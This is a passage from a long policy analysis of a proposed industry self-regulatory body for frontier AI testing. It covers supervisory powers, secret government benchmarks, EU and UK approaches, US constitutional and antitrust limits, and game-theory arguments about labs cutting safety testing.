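An SRO can also avoid a difficult subject by proposing nothing. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can partly remedy this. It supervises the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, the SRO that writes reliability standards for the power grid, and can order the corporation to propose a standard on a specific matter. The commission can approve the proposal or send it back, but under the Federal Power Act it cannot write a standard itself. Thomas adds that it cannot impose consequences for an inadequate response.

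The SEC can write the rule itself, but only through formal rulemaking. Thomas would combine this power with the power to request rules, so the supervisor of an AI body could ask for a rule on a named topic by a legal deadline and impose its own if the response was inadequate.

Suppose a new model proved good at a kind of biological work that the existing trial did not include. The supervisor might give the SRO 60 days to propose a new task and a pass mark. The labs would know that if they stalled, officials would choose both.

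Thomas worries that a politicised supervisor could use this power to take over the drafting altogether. The proposed safeguards would confine the supervisor to subjects within the SRO's legal scope, require public comment on its requests and reasons for its decisions, and let courts settle disputes. These safeguards are sensible, but each gives a reluctant industry another way to delay. Labs have little reason to fear the supervisor's power if its staff cannot write a workable test. Some form of government approval is probably also constitutionally required.

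#### Small changes take effect at once

Test questions leak, and models outgrow them, so an SRO cannot wait months for permission to replace one.

An AI body could have a fast track like the one that lets FINRA change its fees, or how it interprets existing rules, without waiting for the SEC. Under the U.S. Code, the fast track also covers purely administrative changes and other matters that the SEC specifies by rule. The SRO itself decides which category a change falls into. In an emergency, any rule change can take effect immediately if the SEC considers it necessary to protect investors or keep markets orderly.

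The fast track would suit replacing leaked questions with new ones of equal difficulty, but not lowering the required confidence from 95 to 80 percent, even if the SRO called that an interpretation of the old rule. Some changes are harder to classify, because a new set of questions can be easier for a model to pass in ways that aren't obvious.

If the SEC later suspends a fast-tracked change, anything done under it while it was in force still stands. Some firms may have paid too much for a few weeks if the change was to a brokers' fee, but if it was to an AI test, a dangerous model could already be in use. A safer version would let stricter tests take effect at once and make looser ones wait for approval. Newcomers would still need some protection, since established labs could adopt a demanding test that they already knew their own models would pass.

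### When the test is secret

For some tests, government knows things that the labs do not. The AI Security Institute argues that state-backed testers can build national security information into their evaluations. In the biological example, officials may know at which steps people trying to make weapons have failed, and the best test would concentrate on those steps. Publishing that test would show anyone else trying to make a weapon where to seek help. Intelligence agencies may also have a better idea of how many people are trying, which affects how large a rise in the success rate the public can tolerate.

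The United States already has a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. Trump's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to develop it within 60 days and to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government therefore decides which models are covered and how they are measured, but developers take part voluntarily and the benchmark does not cover biological weapons.

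Once a model crosses the secret threshold, the government asks the participating developer for access up to 30 days before the first release to trusted partners. The White House completed its wider voluntary testing framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no qualified outsider can catch a mistake. It proposes independent assessment by federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and technical staff and do not depend on AI developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

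This would take longer and cost more. The centres would also be less independent of the government than of the labs, because they work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could still find technical errors, but would be in a weak position to challenge the department's view of how much risk is acceptable.

Secrecy causes problems for an industry body as well. An AI body's findings could themselves be national security assets, whereas the Council on Foreign Relations article notes that no FINRA examination has ever produced such information. The body's access to every lab's unreleased models would also make it a prime target for spies. Thomas notes that foreign nationals cannot get the clearances needed for sensitive cyber or biological tests, so some of a lab's own engineers might be unable to learn why their model had failed. A workable rule would have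 to give the lab enough information to correct the model without revealing the test.

Securities law again offers two ways to bring in an agency with special knowledge. Before the SEC approves certain brokers' rules on government bonds, it must consult the Treasury and answer its written comments. If the Treasury warns that a rule would harm the market, the SEC can approve it only after finding it necessary despite the warning. The law is stricter for some clearing houses, which settle trades. If a clearing house's own regulator finds in time that a rule would endanger customers' money or securities, the SEC must reject it.

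An AI law could copy either arrangement, by requiring a security agency to comment on the SRO's biological tests or by letting it veto them. Required comments would leave a clearer record of who accepted the risk, at least for people cleared to read it. A veto would give secret evidence more weight, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether an objection was justified or excessive.

Where the experts work also matters. By October 2026 CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. The move might improve coordination between agencies, but it would also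 bring the people who judge the tests closer to the president's political staff.

### The European Union: a law, a code and standards

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, puts broad duties on developers and leaves most of the detail to other documents. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", a tenth of the threshold Thomas suggests. The European Commission can change the threshold and can designate models below it as posing systemic risk. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

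A code of practice explains how to meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it with comments from developers, researchers and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. European standards bodies are expected to write formal technical standards later. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025, but a developer that does not sign must show in some other way that it obeys the law.

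In the biological example, the Act would cover the new model, and the code would call for the lab to examine biological risk. The lab would then define the level of risk it considered acceptable, justify it, and report to the Commission's AI Office. So the EU has put coverage into law but lets the developer make the first proposal on acceptable risk, the most political of the five decisions. The AI Office can question a weak proposal, but it has no common threshold to judge it against.

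The Commission also has a power similar to the one Thomas wants for an American supervisor. It could have written common rules itself if the experts had failed to finish the code in time or the AI Office had found it inadequate. The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the Commission's power to enforce them with fines of up to 3 percent of a developer's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

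### Britain: shared practice without a mandate

Britain has expert public testers but no comparable law. On 12 October the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out a plan to develop good technical practice with the labs and others. The institute argues that AI has advanced faster than several of the methods for managing its risks, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a model is still in development. A test just before release would come too late for those dangers.

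The institute said it did not want to impose requirements, but it hopes the agreed practices will later inform formal technical standards. This approach could greatly improve what testers measure and how they run the test, because labs and officials both gain from better methods. Companies still decide the pass mark and the consequences of failure, at least for now.

British MPs thought that was not enough. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published five weeks later by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded that decisions about the risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". The committee found ten gaps in the British system, including the lack of defined risk thresholds, a legal right to examine models, and a power to restrict or halt their deployment.

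The committee also noted that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the government and the company assess safety differently. In the volunteer trial, for instance, the institute could conclude that the model might raise the success rate by 18 points, and the lab could reply that the best estimate was 8 and release the model anyway.

The institute might not get access to the model at all. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but warn that its access depends on the labs' goodwill and has come under threat. A British law could make access a condition of selling models in Britain. The law would have less influence over development, since most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China.

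## What US law requires of an industry body that binds its members

An AI body created by Congress would mainly have to satisfy the US Constitution, which limits how much power Congress can give a private body. SAFA has no statute behind it, so it would mainly have to satisfy antitrust law, which limits what competing firms can agree to do on their own.

### Government must keep the final say

Courts call the constitutional limit the private nondelegation doctrine. The government may use private help, but it may not give a private body regulatory power without supervising how the body uses it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two disputes over coal.

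In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a scheme in which Congress had based wage and hour rules for coal miners on agreements between the largest producers and their workers. The justices objected that the large producers competed with the smaller firms they would bind, and so lacked the disinterest of public officials.

Congress then amended the law. Boards of producers could propose minimum prices to a federal commission, which could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld this version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins* (1940), because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance".

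If Congress let Google, OpenAI and Anthropic set a compulsory test for a smaller lab, it would repeat the mistake it made in the 1936 case. The three companies could probably lawfully propose the same test to an agency free to reject or rewrite it.

The supervising agency does not have to be strict. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), opponents of a telephone subsidy fund complained that the Federal Communications Commission rubber-stamped the work of the private company that runs it. The Supreme Court found it sufficient that the company's recommendations could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". An agency that approved every rule an AI body proposed might therefore satisfy the Constitution without making any of those rules safer.

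FINRA's fast track, which skips prior SEC approval, is harder to reconcile with that reasoning. An AI body that used a fast track for new test questions would have a stronger legal position if the supervisor had already approved the method for writing them.

### The horse-racing cases

In 2020 Congress authorised a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) supervises it. Congress copied the scheme from securities law but left out the supervisor's power to change the rules. When the authority restricted the kinds of horseshoes allowed in races, the FTC told objectors that it could not question the policy.

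The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, held this system unconstitutional in 2022. In response, Congress gave the FTC the power to cancel, add to or modify the authority's rules, and the Fifth and Sixth Circuits have since upheld the amended rulemaking system. Thomas wants an AI supervisor to have a similar power, so the safety argument supports what the law requires.

The two courts disagree about enforcement. Judge Duncan (2026) wrote for the Fifth Circuit on 11 June, in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, that the law let the authority investigate, search, fine and sue without asking the FTC. The FTC could reverse a fine later, but by then a horse owner might have paid or settled. Duncan compared this to letting private car enthusiasts pull drivers over and write speeding tickets, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards.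 By June the authority's website listed more than 3,300 enforcement rulings.

The Sixth Circuit upheld the enforcement system in December 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court relied on the FTC's power to review penalties afresh and to write rules requiring the authority to get permission before acting. Two days later, the FTC approved a rule requiring its permission for subpoenas and civil suits.

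The government's brief defending the law before the Supreme Court, *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026), mentions the new rule and gives the example of a jockey who strikes a horse too often. The authority watches a video of the race, and the FTC can watch the same video and decide for itself. An agency supervising an AI SRO would have more trouble checking its work, since the agency would need access to the model and the test, and enough computing power to rerun the test.

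The government has asked the Supreme Court to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling, and its petition was still pending on 8 September 2026. If the justices side with the Fifth Circuit, a government agency supervising an AI SRO would have to control investigations and penalties from the start. The agency would then need many of the expert staff that an SRO is supposed to save the government from hiring.

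The Fifth Circuit also rejected a claim that the law put self-interested people in charge of their competitors. The trial court had found that the plaintiffs failed to show that any of the authority's directors had such a financial interest, and five of the nine board members come from outside the industry. An AI body with lab executives on its board would be easier to challenge on this ground, because those executives would vote on rules for their rivals.

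### Alpine Securities against FINRA

FINRA has also faced a court challenge. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered Alpine Securities, a broker, to stop charging unreasonable fees. Alpine had raised its account fee from $100 a year to $5,000 a month. FINRA later alleged that Alpine had broken the order more than 35,000 times, and began an expedited proceeding to expel it. Expulsion would have shut Alpine out of the industry before the SEC had reviewed the case.

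In *Alpine Securities Corporation v. Financial Industry Regulatory Authority* (2024), the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had fully reviewed the decision or the time for requesting review had run out. The court thought that expulsion without government review probably violated the nondelegation doctrine. The ruling was preliminary and allowed the expedited proceeding to continue.

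The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. On 23 April 2026 a federal trial judge, Beryl Howell, dismissed Alpine's whole complaint. FINRA won on seven of the eight counts, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that Alpine would have to take the remaining count, which claimed a right to a jury trial, directly to an appeals court. Alpine planned to appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

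*FINRA Under Fire*, by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes *Smith v. SEC*, a March 2026 decision in which the Sixth Circuit rejected Eric Smith's challenge to a FINRA penalty because he had not raised his constitutional arguments before the SEC. But two of the three judges suggested that he might otherwise have had a right to a jury, since the charges resembled fraud. An AI lab accused of lying about its test results could make a similar argument, and a jury trial would be much slower than a hearing before an SRO's own panel.

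Blocking a model's release is the AI penalty closest to expulsion. The Cato Institute commentary points out that billions of dollars and a company's competitive position could depend on a private body's decision. A lab would probably ask, as Alpine did, for a government review before the decision took effect. But if the lab could keep selling the model during the review, the public might face the danger the test was meant to prevent.

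Congress could avoid this problem by forbidding a lab to release a covered model until the supervisor had cleared it. The SRO would run the tests and recommend a decision, but a government official would be responsible for keeping the model off the market during the review.

### Would a FINRA for AI survive in court?

Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026) presents an August paper by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law. Frazier sees a serious argument for giving private experts substantial regulatory authority, because the labs know more about AI than the government does, regulatory procedures are slow, and other countries might accept independent tests more readily than tests run by the US government alone. But Frazier considers the argument incomplete. Audited self-regulation has failed in recurring ways, and its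 advocates may not fully acknowledge the constitutional barriers.

The recent cases support the warning about barriers, though more for enforcement than for rulemaking. An AI body would face fairly little legal risk if it only proposed rules to a supervisor with full power to change them. Whether it could also investigate and punish labs would depend on how the Supreme Court resolves the horse-racing dispute.

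Zac Morgan of the Washington Legal Foundation, which litigates for free markets and limited government, argues that FINRA is unconstitutional and that an AI version would be too. Morgan relies on the Appointments Clause, which governs how federal officers are chosen and requires the president to appoint the most senior ones with the Senate's consent. FINRA's officials enforce federal law but were not appointed this way.

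Courts have mostly avoided that conclusion by treating SROs as private bodies, to which the clause does not apply. The Fifth Circuit did so for the horse-racing authority. Gulf Coast Racing, one of the losing plaintiffs, has asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. In September, the site Supreme Court Report, which tracks the Court's docket, estimated a 28 percent chance that the Court would hear the case, against a base rate of 4.1 percent.

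Some courts decide whether a corporation is part of the government by asking whether Congress created it by statute, whether it serves governmental objectives, and whether the government has permanent authority to appoint most of its directors. The last criterion makes a credible AI body harder to design. A board with a majority of government appointees would be less likely to favour the labs, but it might turn the SRO into a government agency, whose leaders would have to be appointed as the Constitution requires.

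The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* favours starting with a voluntary body and calls any later move to compulsory membership "the constitutional hinge". Congress made that move with brokers, most of whom did not have to join an SRO until 1983. While membership was voluntary, an AI body could learn a lot about testing, but a lab could ignore its findings.

### The president's power over the supervisor

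Since the agency must have the final say, it matters who controls it. In 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without giving any of the reasons the law required. Thomas explains that, after *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can remove the heads of independent agencies at will. Thomas therefore sees no reason to prefer an independent agency as the supervisor, and would choose the supervising agency for its expertise.

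In Thomas's design, the SRO's independence would come from its board, whose members would serve staggered terms of more than four years and could be removed only by the board itself. A president who wanted easier tests could still tell the supervisor to reject the SRO's hard tests or write easier ones itself. If Congress took away the supervisor's power over the rules to prevent this, the courts would probably strike the rules down.

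Labs that lost an argument over a rule inside the SRO could also lobby the White House. Thomas would require the supervisor to publish its reasons, which would at least make it easier to see when the technical staff had been overruled for political reasons.

Like appeals to the SEC, the doctrine does little about an SRO that is too lenient. Coal producers, horse owners and brokers brought these cases because they objected to being regulated. A member of the public who thought an AI test was too easy could not bring a similar claim, since the SRO would not have used any power against them. A government veto makes an SRO more credible only if the supervisor is able and willing to reject weak rules.

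### What rival labs may agree to do

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The Justice Department can prosecute serious violations as crimes, and businesses or customers harmed by an illegal agreement can sue for three times their losses.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic may each delay a model on their own, but if they agreed to hold back their next models for three months, that would look like competitors agreeing to limit supply. Hassabis's idea that a standards body could coordinate a slowdown would carry the same antitrust risk.

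Safety would be a weak defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous engineering. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and said that exceptions for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. Courts would probably leave it to Congress to make an exception for AI, even if a lab pointed out that an AI catastrophe would be far worse than a badly built bridge.

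The labs would also run a risk if they punished an outsider together, for instance by agreeing not to rent computing power from any company that hosted an uncertified model. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), a guild of dress designers had refused to sell to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild ran its own tribunals and fined members who broke the boycott. The Court ruled against it and described it as "an extra-governmental agency".

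US law generally allows labs to agree on how to measure a dangerous capability, publish a benchmark and warn each other about security flaws, as long as each decides for itself when to release its models and what to charge. A certificate is easier to defend in court if it is based on published technical criteria, any lab can apply on equal terms and rejected applicants can appeal. Courts care about these procedures because companies can use a safety standard to shut out rivals.

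The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives qualifying standards bodies some extra protection. Courts must weigh the benefits of a body's standards work against the harm to competition, and a body that has notified the government of its work pays only actual damages. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process. A SAFA run by three labs might struggle to show balance. The Act also does not protect the companies that take part.

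SAFA could also ask the Justice Department to state in advance whether it would challenge a particular plan. A favourable answer would reassure the labs, though private plaintiffs could still sue.

### The Defense Production Act

The president can protect some cooperation among competitors from antitrust claims without a new law. The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors to meet a threat to national defence. The attorney general must first find that an agreement less harmful to competition would not achieve the purpose. Companies that keep to the approved terms have a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let medical equipment suppliers coordinate during the pandemic.

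Thomas suggests using the Act to set up an early version of an AI SRO. The body would write testing guidelines and submit them to CAISI for approval, and the government could make compliance a condition of federal contracts. An approved agreement might even cover a coordinated delay, if officials accepted that national defence required one.

The Act would not force any lab to join, and a company that did not need federal contracts could stay out. The arrangement would also depend heavily on the White House, which could approve weak terms or let the agreement lapse.

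### SAFA compared with an SRO created by Congress

SAFA would get its powers from contracts with its members. The nondelegation doctrine would not restrict it, because Congress would have given it no government power. The doctrine would apply if Congress ordered every lab to obey whatever standards SAFA later adopted. An agency could avoid the problem by reviewing a particular version of a standard and adopting it as its own rule.

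For example, SAFA could publish the biological trial, with its limit of 10 percentage points, and ask its members to use it. If Meta did not join and released a model that failed the trial, SAFA could criticise the release but not stop it. An SRO created by Congress could require Meta to run the trial if the supervisor had approved the limit.

| Rule or penalty | SAFA without a statute | SRO created by Congress |
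|---|---|---|
| Publish a test | Yes | Yes |
| Require a test before release | Only for labs that agree, and they can leave | Yes, once the supervisor approves the rule |
| Make all labs delay their releases | High antitrust risk without an approved defence agreement | Yes, if the statute allows it and the supervisor approves |
| Inspect records or impose fines | Only as far as a lab's contract allows | Yes, but courts disagree about how closely the supervisor must control it |
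| Expel a lab | Yes, but the lab can still sell its models | Probably only after government review, if labs must belong in order to sell |
| Block a release | No, unless the lab has agreed to it | Safest if the supervisor makes the decision |
| Bind a lab that refuses to join | No | Yes |

Thomas would have Congress write an explicit antitrust exception for safety coordination into the statute, and two older stock exchange cases show why. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had made its members cut their private wire connections to two Texas securities dealers, without giving the dealers a reason or a hearing. The Supreme Court held that the exchange's duty to regulate itself under federal law did not exempt this from antitrust law. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court did exempt the exchange's fixed commissions, because the SEC had the power to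 review them and had used it. An AI body that relied on an implied exemption would therefore have a stronger case if its supervisor actively reviewed its rules.

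## The case for letting the industry write the rules

Thomas made the fullest case for an AI SRO under government supervision in an April article. Thomas argues that competition pushes labs to cut safety work, and that government knows too little and moves too slowly to correct this on its own. An SRO could draw on the labs' knowledge, change its rules quickly and pay for good staff. In July Thomas added that members would want the body to check their rivals.

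People with very different politics have supported the idea. In Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission under President Obama, and Blair Levin called for a supervised process for writing safety standards, modelled on FINRA and the electricity grid's SRO. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists Dave McCormick, a Republican senator, as a supporter of a FINRA for AI. In July, David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, preferred the idea to direct government regulation, according to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026). A month later he had turned against it, warning that voluntary standards would become compulsory (Benzinga, *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'*, 2026).

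### Competition makes labs cut safety work

A lab that spends longer on testing releases its models later, so it loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. Each lab therefore has a reason to cut its testing, even if all of them would prefer that nobody did. Economists call this a collective-action problem.

Each lab either tests its new model fully or cuts the tests short. The numbers show what each outcome is worth to a lab, counting profits and the risk of an accident.

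| | Lab B tests | Lab B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A cuts** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by cutting. If B cuts, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by cutting. A does better by cutting in both cases, and so does B. So they both cut and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had tested.

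Suppose a rule takes 2 points from any lab that cuts its tests. Cutting is then worth 2 if the rival tests and 0 if the rival cuts, while testing is still worth 3 and 1, so testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Any penalty above 1 point would be enough if inspectors caught every lab that cut its tests, but if they caught only half, the penalty would have to be above 2.

The penalty works only if a lab cannot leave the body. If B can leave, it gets 4 by leaving and cutting safety while A stays and gets 1. A then does better by leaving too. This is why Thomas wants compulsory membership. If every competitor had to meet the same standard, a lab would no longer fall behind by investing in safety. A voluntary body such as SAFA cannot enforce the penalty on a lab that would rather leave than pay.

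But labs may hold back without the threat of a penalty if they fear disaster enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Both race when that risk is low, but when it is high, constant racing is no longer in either firm's interest and the leader pauses. At risk levels in between, the firms may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do.

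To show the middle case in the two-lab game, suppose the danger is greater than the table assumes, so that both labs lose a further 1.5 points whenever either one cuts. A lab that cuts alone now gets 2.5, less than the 3 it would get by testing. Two labs that trust each other will both test. But a lab that expects its rival to cut will cut too, since it gets 0.5 that way and loses 0.5 by testing. These labs need reassurance more than punishment, and a voluntary body could provide it by letting each see the other's test results.

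Counting on fear would be risky, though. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, whereas an AI disaster could kill people who have no stake in any lab. A lab may not slow down until the risk is far higher than the public would accept. Fudenberg and Koh also find that firms are less likely to hold back if they can hide their progress for a while, because a firm that pushes ahead can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. AI labs can hide their progress on models they have not released.

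The real industry also has more than two labs, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. The labs have already shortened tests and weakened promises while warning of catastrophe, so fear alone does not seem to have kept them careful.

But some labs may not want the extra testing even if everyone else does it. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always develop safely expect 59 points each over the whole race, while two who always develop unsafely expect 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a disaster. Safe development is therefore better for both only if the chance of disaster is above about 13 percent. Labs that put the risk lower would vote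 for weak tests, and an industry body they controlled would write weak tests into its rules.

The race is a good argument for a binding rule, but not for having the industry write it, because a government agency could impose the same penalty. The case for an industry body depends on whether it would write better rules, or write them sooner, than an agency would.

### The labs know more than a regulator can learn in time

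To judge a model's dangers, an outsider needs to know about its training data, its training methods and the results of its developer's own tests. Thomas points out that some of this is a trade secret and some is tacit knowledge, which engineers picked up from experience and may never have written down. For example, an engineer might know from months of failed experiments which test results to distrust. In the paper presented on Legal Theory Blog, Kevin Frazier adds that government is also poorly placed to judge the labs' remedies.

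Congress could give a regulator much of this knowledge by law. According to the Council on Foreign Relations article, labs currently let evaluators in at their own discretion, under a nondisclosure agreement and for one release at a time. A statute could instead give the regulator a right to see documents, interview staff and test unreleased models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes another option, having outside auditors check the labs' safety claims, including whether a company has described its methods in enough detail for others with similar access to reproduce them. Governments can also hire people who know how to test a model, as Britain has done.

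Thomas replies that the knowledge goes out of date quickly, so a regulator would have to keep attracting people who had recently worked on frontier models. The US government has not been good at this. Kahn reports that Chris Fall resigned as head of CAISI in July 2026 after about three months. The Trump administration had already replaced its original choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. A government that turns away people from the labs loses much of the expertise it needs. Thomas proposes that the labs instead lend researchers to the SRO's technical committees, which would write the audit rules.

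The labs on those committees would have strong reasons to keep secrets from each other. OpenAI is unlikely to explain its training methods to a committee that includes a Google engineer, so permanent staff with a duty of confidentiality would have to inspect individual models, but a government agency could employ such staff too. The labs' knowledge is more useful for designing tests, since engineers can often explain how to measure a danger without revealing how they built their product.

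### An SRO can change its rules faster

Thomas observes that rules written for GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, would have needed substantial revision for GPT-4 three years later. Congress cannot pass a new law for every generation of models, and courts take even longer to develop rules through individual cases. FINRA can make rules much faster than either.

Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy makes a conservative version of this argument in the Washington Examiner. Hoefer quotes CAISI's view that testers of frontier models need "large-scale, quick-turnaround, high-signal evaluations", and doubts that ordinary federal rulemaking can keep up.

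The Cato Institute commentary makes the best case against letting the industry write the rules. The more power a private body has over the labs, the more government control the US Constitution requires, and that control brings back the approvals, appeals and delays that self-regulation was meant to avoid. This has already happened in securities self-regulation.

But different decisions need different amounts of supervision. Cato's writers would themselves let technical standards change continuously. They suggest that a model with minor faults could receive a provisional certificate and a deadline for fixing them, while a decision to keep a model off the market would get a full government review. Congress could set time limits for those reviews. An SRO would then replace outdated tests quickly, but it would block a dangerous model no faster than an agency would, because an agency would have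 to approve the decision.

Thomas also compares the SRO mainly with Congress and the courts, which are slow. A fairer comparison is with an agency that Congress has allowed to update its tests without the usual procedures. An SRO might still be faster, but by less. Its members could also use that speed to loosen a test that was delaying their releases.

A voluntary body could move fastest, since it needs nobody's approval. It could publish a new test the day after a dangerous capability appeared, though a lab that disliked the test could ignore it.

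### Industry fees can pay for engineers and computers

Hassabis wants industry funding to pay for computing power and attract excellent staff. Thomas estimates that a good engineer costs $1 million a year, so 100 engineers would cost $100 million a year. Excluding computing power, a dozen labs sharing that cost would each pay about $8 million, or less than 1 percent of a $1 billion annual research and development budget.

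Fees also free the body from the yearly budget fights in Congress, as Hoefer points out. Thomas proposes collecting them from the companies that supply computing power, as a percentage of spending on it, with Congress setting upper and lower limits. The suppliers would pass the cost on to their customers, so foreign developers whose models ran on American computers would contribute too. No single lab could threaten the budget by withholding its share. The body would still depend on the industry for its money, which could bias its decisions.

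Thomas concedes that Congress could give a government regulator the same advantages. It could allow salaries above the civil-service scale, charge the industry fees, shorten the comment periods for new rules and put industry experts on technical committees. But Thomas argues that Congress is unwilling to let public employees earn $1 million, and that it has never given a direct regulator this combination of powers, though it has repeatedly given them to SROs.

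Congress has granted some of these powers separately. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, charges those banks fees and sets its own pay scale, although its salaries are far below $1 million. Creating an AI SRO with compulsory membership and an exception from antitrust law would already require an unusual statute, and a Congress willing to pass one could also authorise high salaries for a few hundred public testers.

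This part of the case depends on what Congress is likely to pass. Thomas thinks an SRO has the best chance because neither opponents of strict regulation nor safety advocates can get a law alone. The opponents want Congress to override state AI laws but need the advocates' votes. The advocates want enforceable rules, which the industry can block. An SRO would give the advocates binding rules and the opponents uniform standards that the labs had helped write. This was a plausible reading of Congress in April, but the Democratic takeover in January 2027 may make the industry's consent less important.

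### Rivals want each other checked

A rule rarely burdens every lab equally. Suppose an SRO requires a month-long biological trial before release. A lab that already runs one loses nothing, and it gains customers if inspectors delay a competitor that doesn't. Thomas infers that some member will always benefit when a rule is enforced. Axios notes that the heads of the main labs have accepted outside checks, at least in principle.

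However, labs that meet regularly may stop acting as rivals. Each of a dozen labs knows it could be investigated next, and may go easy on a competitor in the hope of similar treatment. Some labs also have a financial interest in others. Google, for example, is a major investor in Anthropic. Members may find it easier to be strict with a newcomer that has no allies on the board.

Competitors can buy access to each other's released models and look for dangerous behaviour, but they cannot examine models that a rival is still using internally. The SRO's own inspectors would have to examine those.

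Thomas relies on legal oversight as well as rivalry. The law would oblige the SRO to enforce its rules, and the supervisor could punish it for failing to do so or act against a lab directly. Thomas also thinks that a small membership would make supervision easier. Bernie Madoff could hide his fraud among thousands of brokers, but a government agency could watch a dozen labs closely. Thomas doubts that compliance costs would keep newcomers out, since training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars.

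These safeguards make rivalry between labs more useful. A lab that suspects a competitor of cheating can complain to the SRO, and then to the supervisor if the SRO does nothing. In a voluntary body, the accused lab could respond to the complaint by resigning.

### The case for a voluntary body

A voluntary body could still use the labs' expertise and pay market salaries, but it would lack the penalty in the two-lab game. Aram Gavoor, a law professor at George Washington University, argues that other incentives could partly replace that penalty. His *Governing AI Without Agencies* (2026) describes bodies that discipline firms through membership, certificates and access to markets. The federal government could strengthen these incentives by tying its own purchases to the body's benchmarks.

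In the game, a certificate worth 1.5 points to any lab that tests would make testing the better choice. Testing would earn 4.5 points against a rival that tests and 2.5 against one that cuts, while cutting would earn 4 and 2. This could work for a lab that sells mainly to government departments or cautious banks. A lab whose customers had never heard of the certificate would still do better by cutting.

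Gavoor expects industry bodies to do much of the rule-making anyway, because Congress is slow and recent Supreme Court decisions have made agency rules easier to challenge. Mueller and Yoo (2026) draw a similar conclusion from the history of digital technology. They say that when ideal regulation is out of reach, the most promising "second-best" approach is voluntary standards written through a process open to many groups. Standards that three labs wrote among themselves would not qualify.

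City Journal, the magazine of the free-market Manhattan Institute, recommends self-regulation partly to head off government rules. It quotes Gavoor's observation that the threat of outside regulation shrinks as an industry's own rules improve. This gives the labs a reason to write good rules while the threat lasts, but also to do no more than is needed to remove it.

Many supporters of a supervised SRO would accept a voluntary one as a first step. Hoefer would start that way and have any later compulsory system expire after five years unless Congress renewed it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, sees the practical appeal of starting with volunteers but says in a comment quoted in Kahn's article that there must be "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. Graham Steele goes further in an essay for the progressive Roosevelt Institute on the lessons of financial crises, accepting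 a narrow role for SROs but not as a substitute for public oversight (Steele, 2026).

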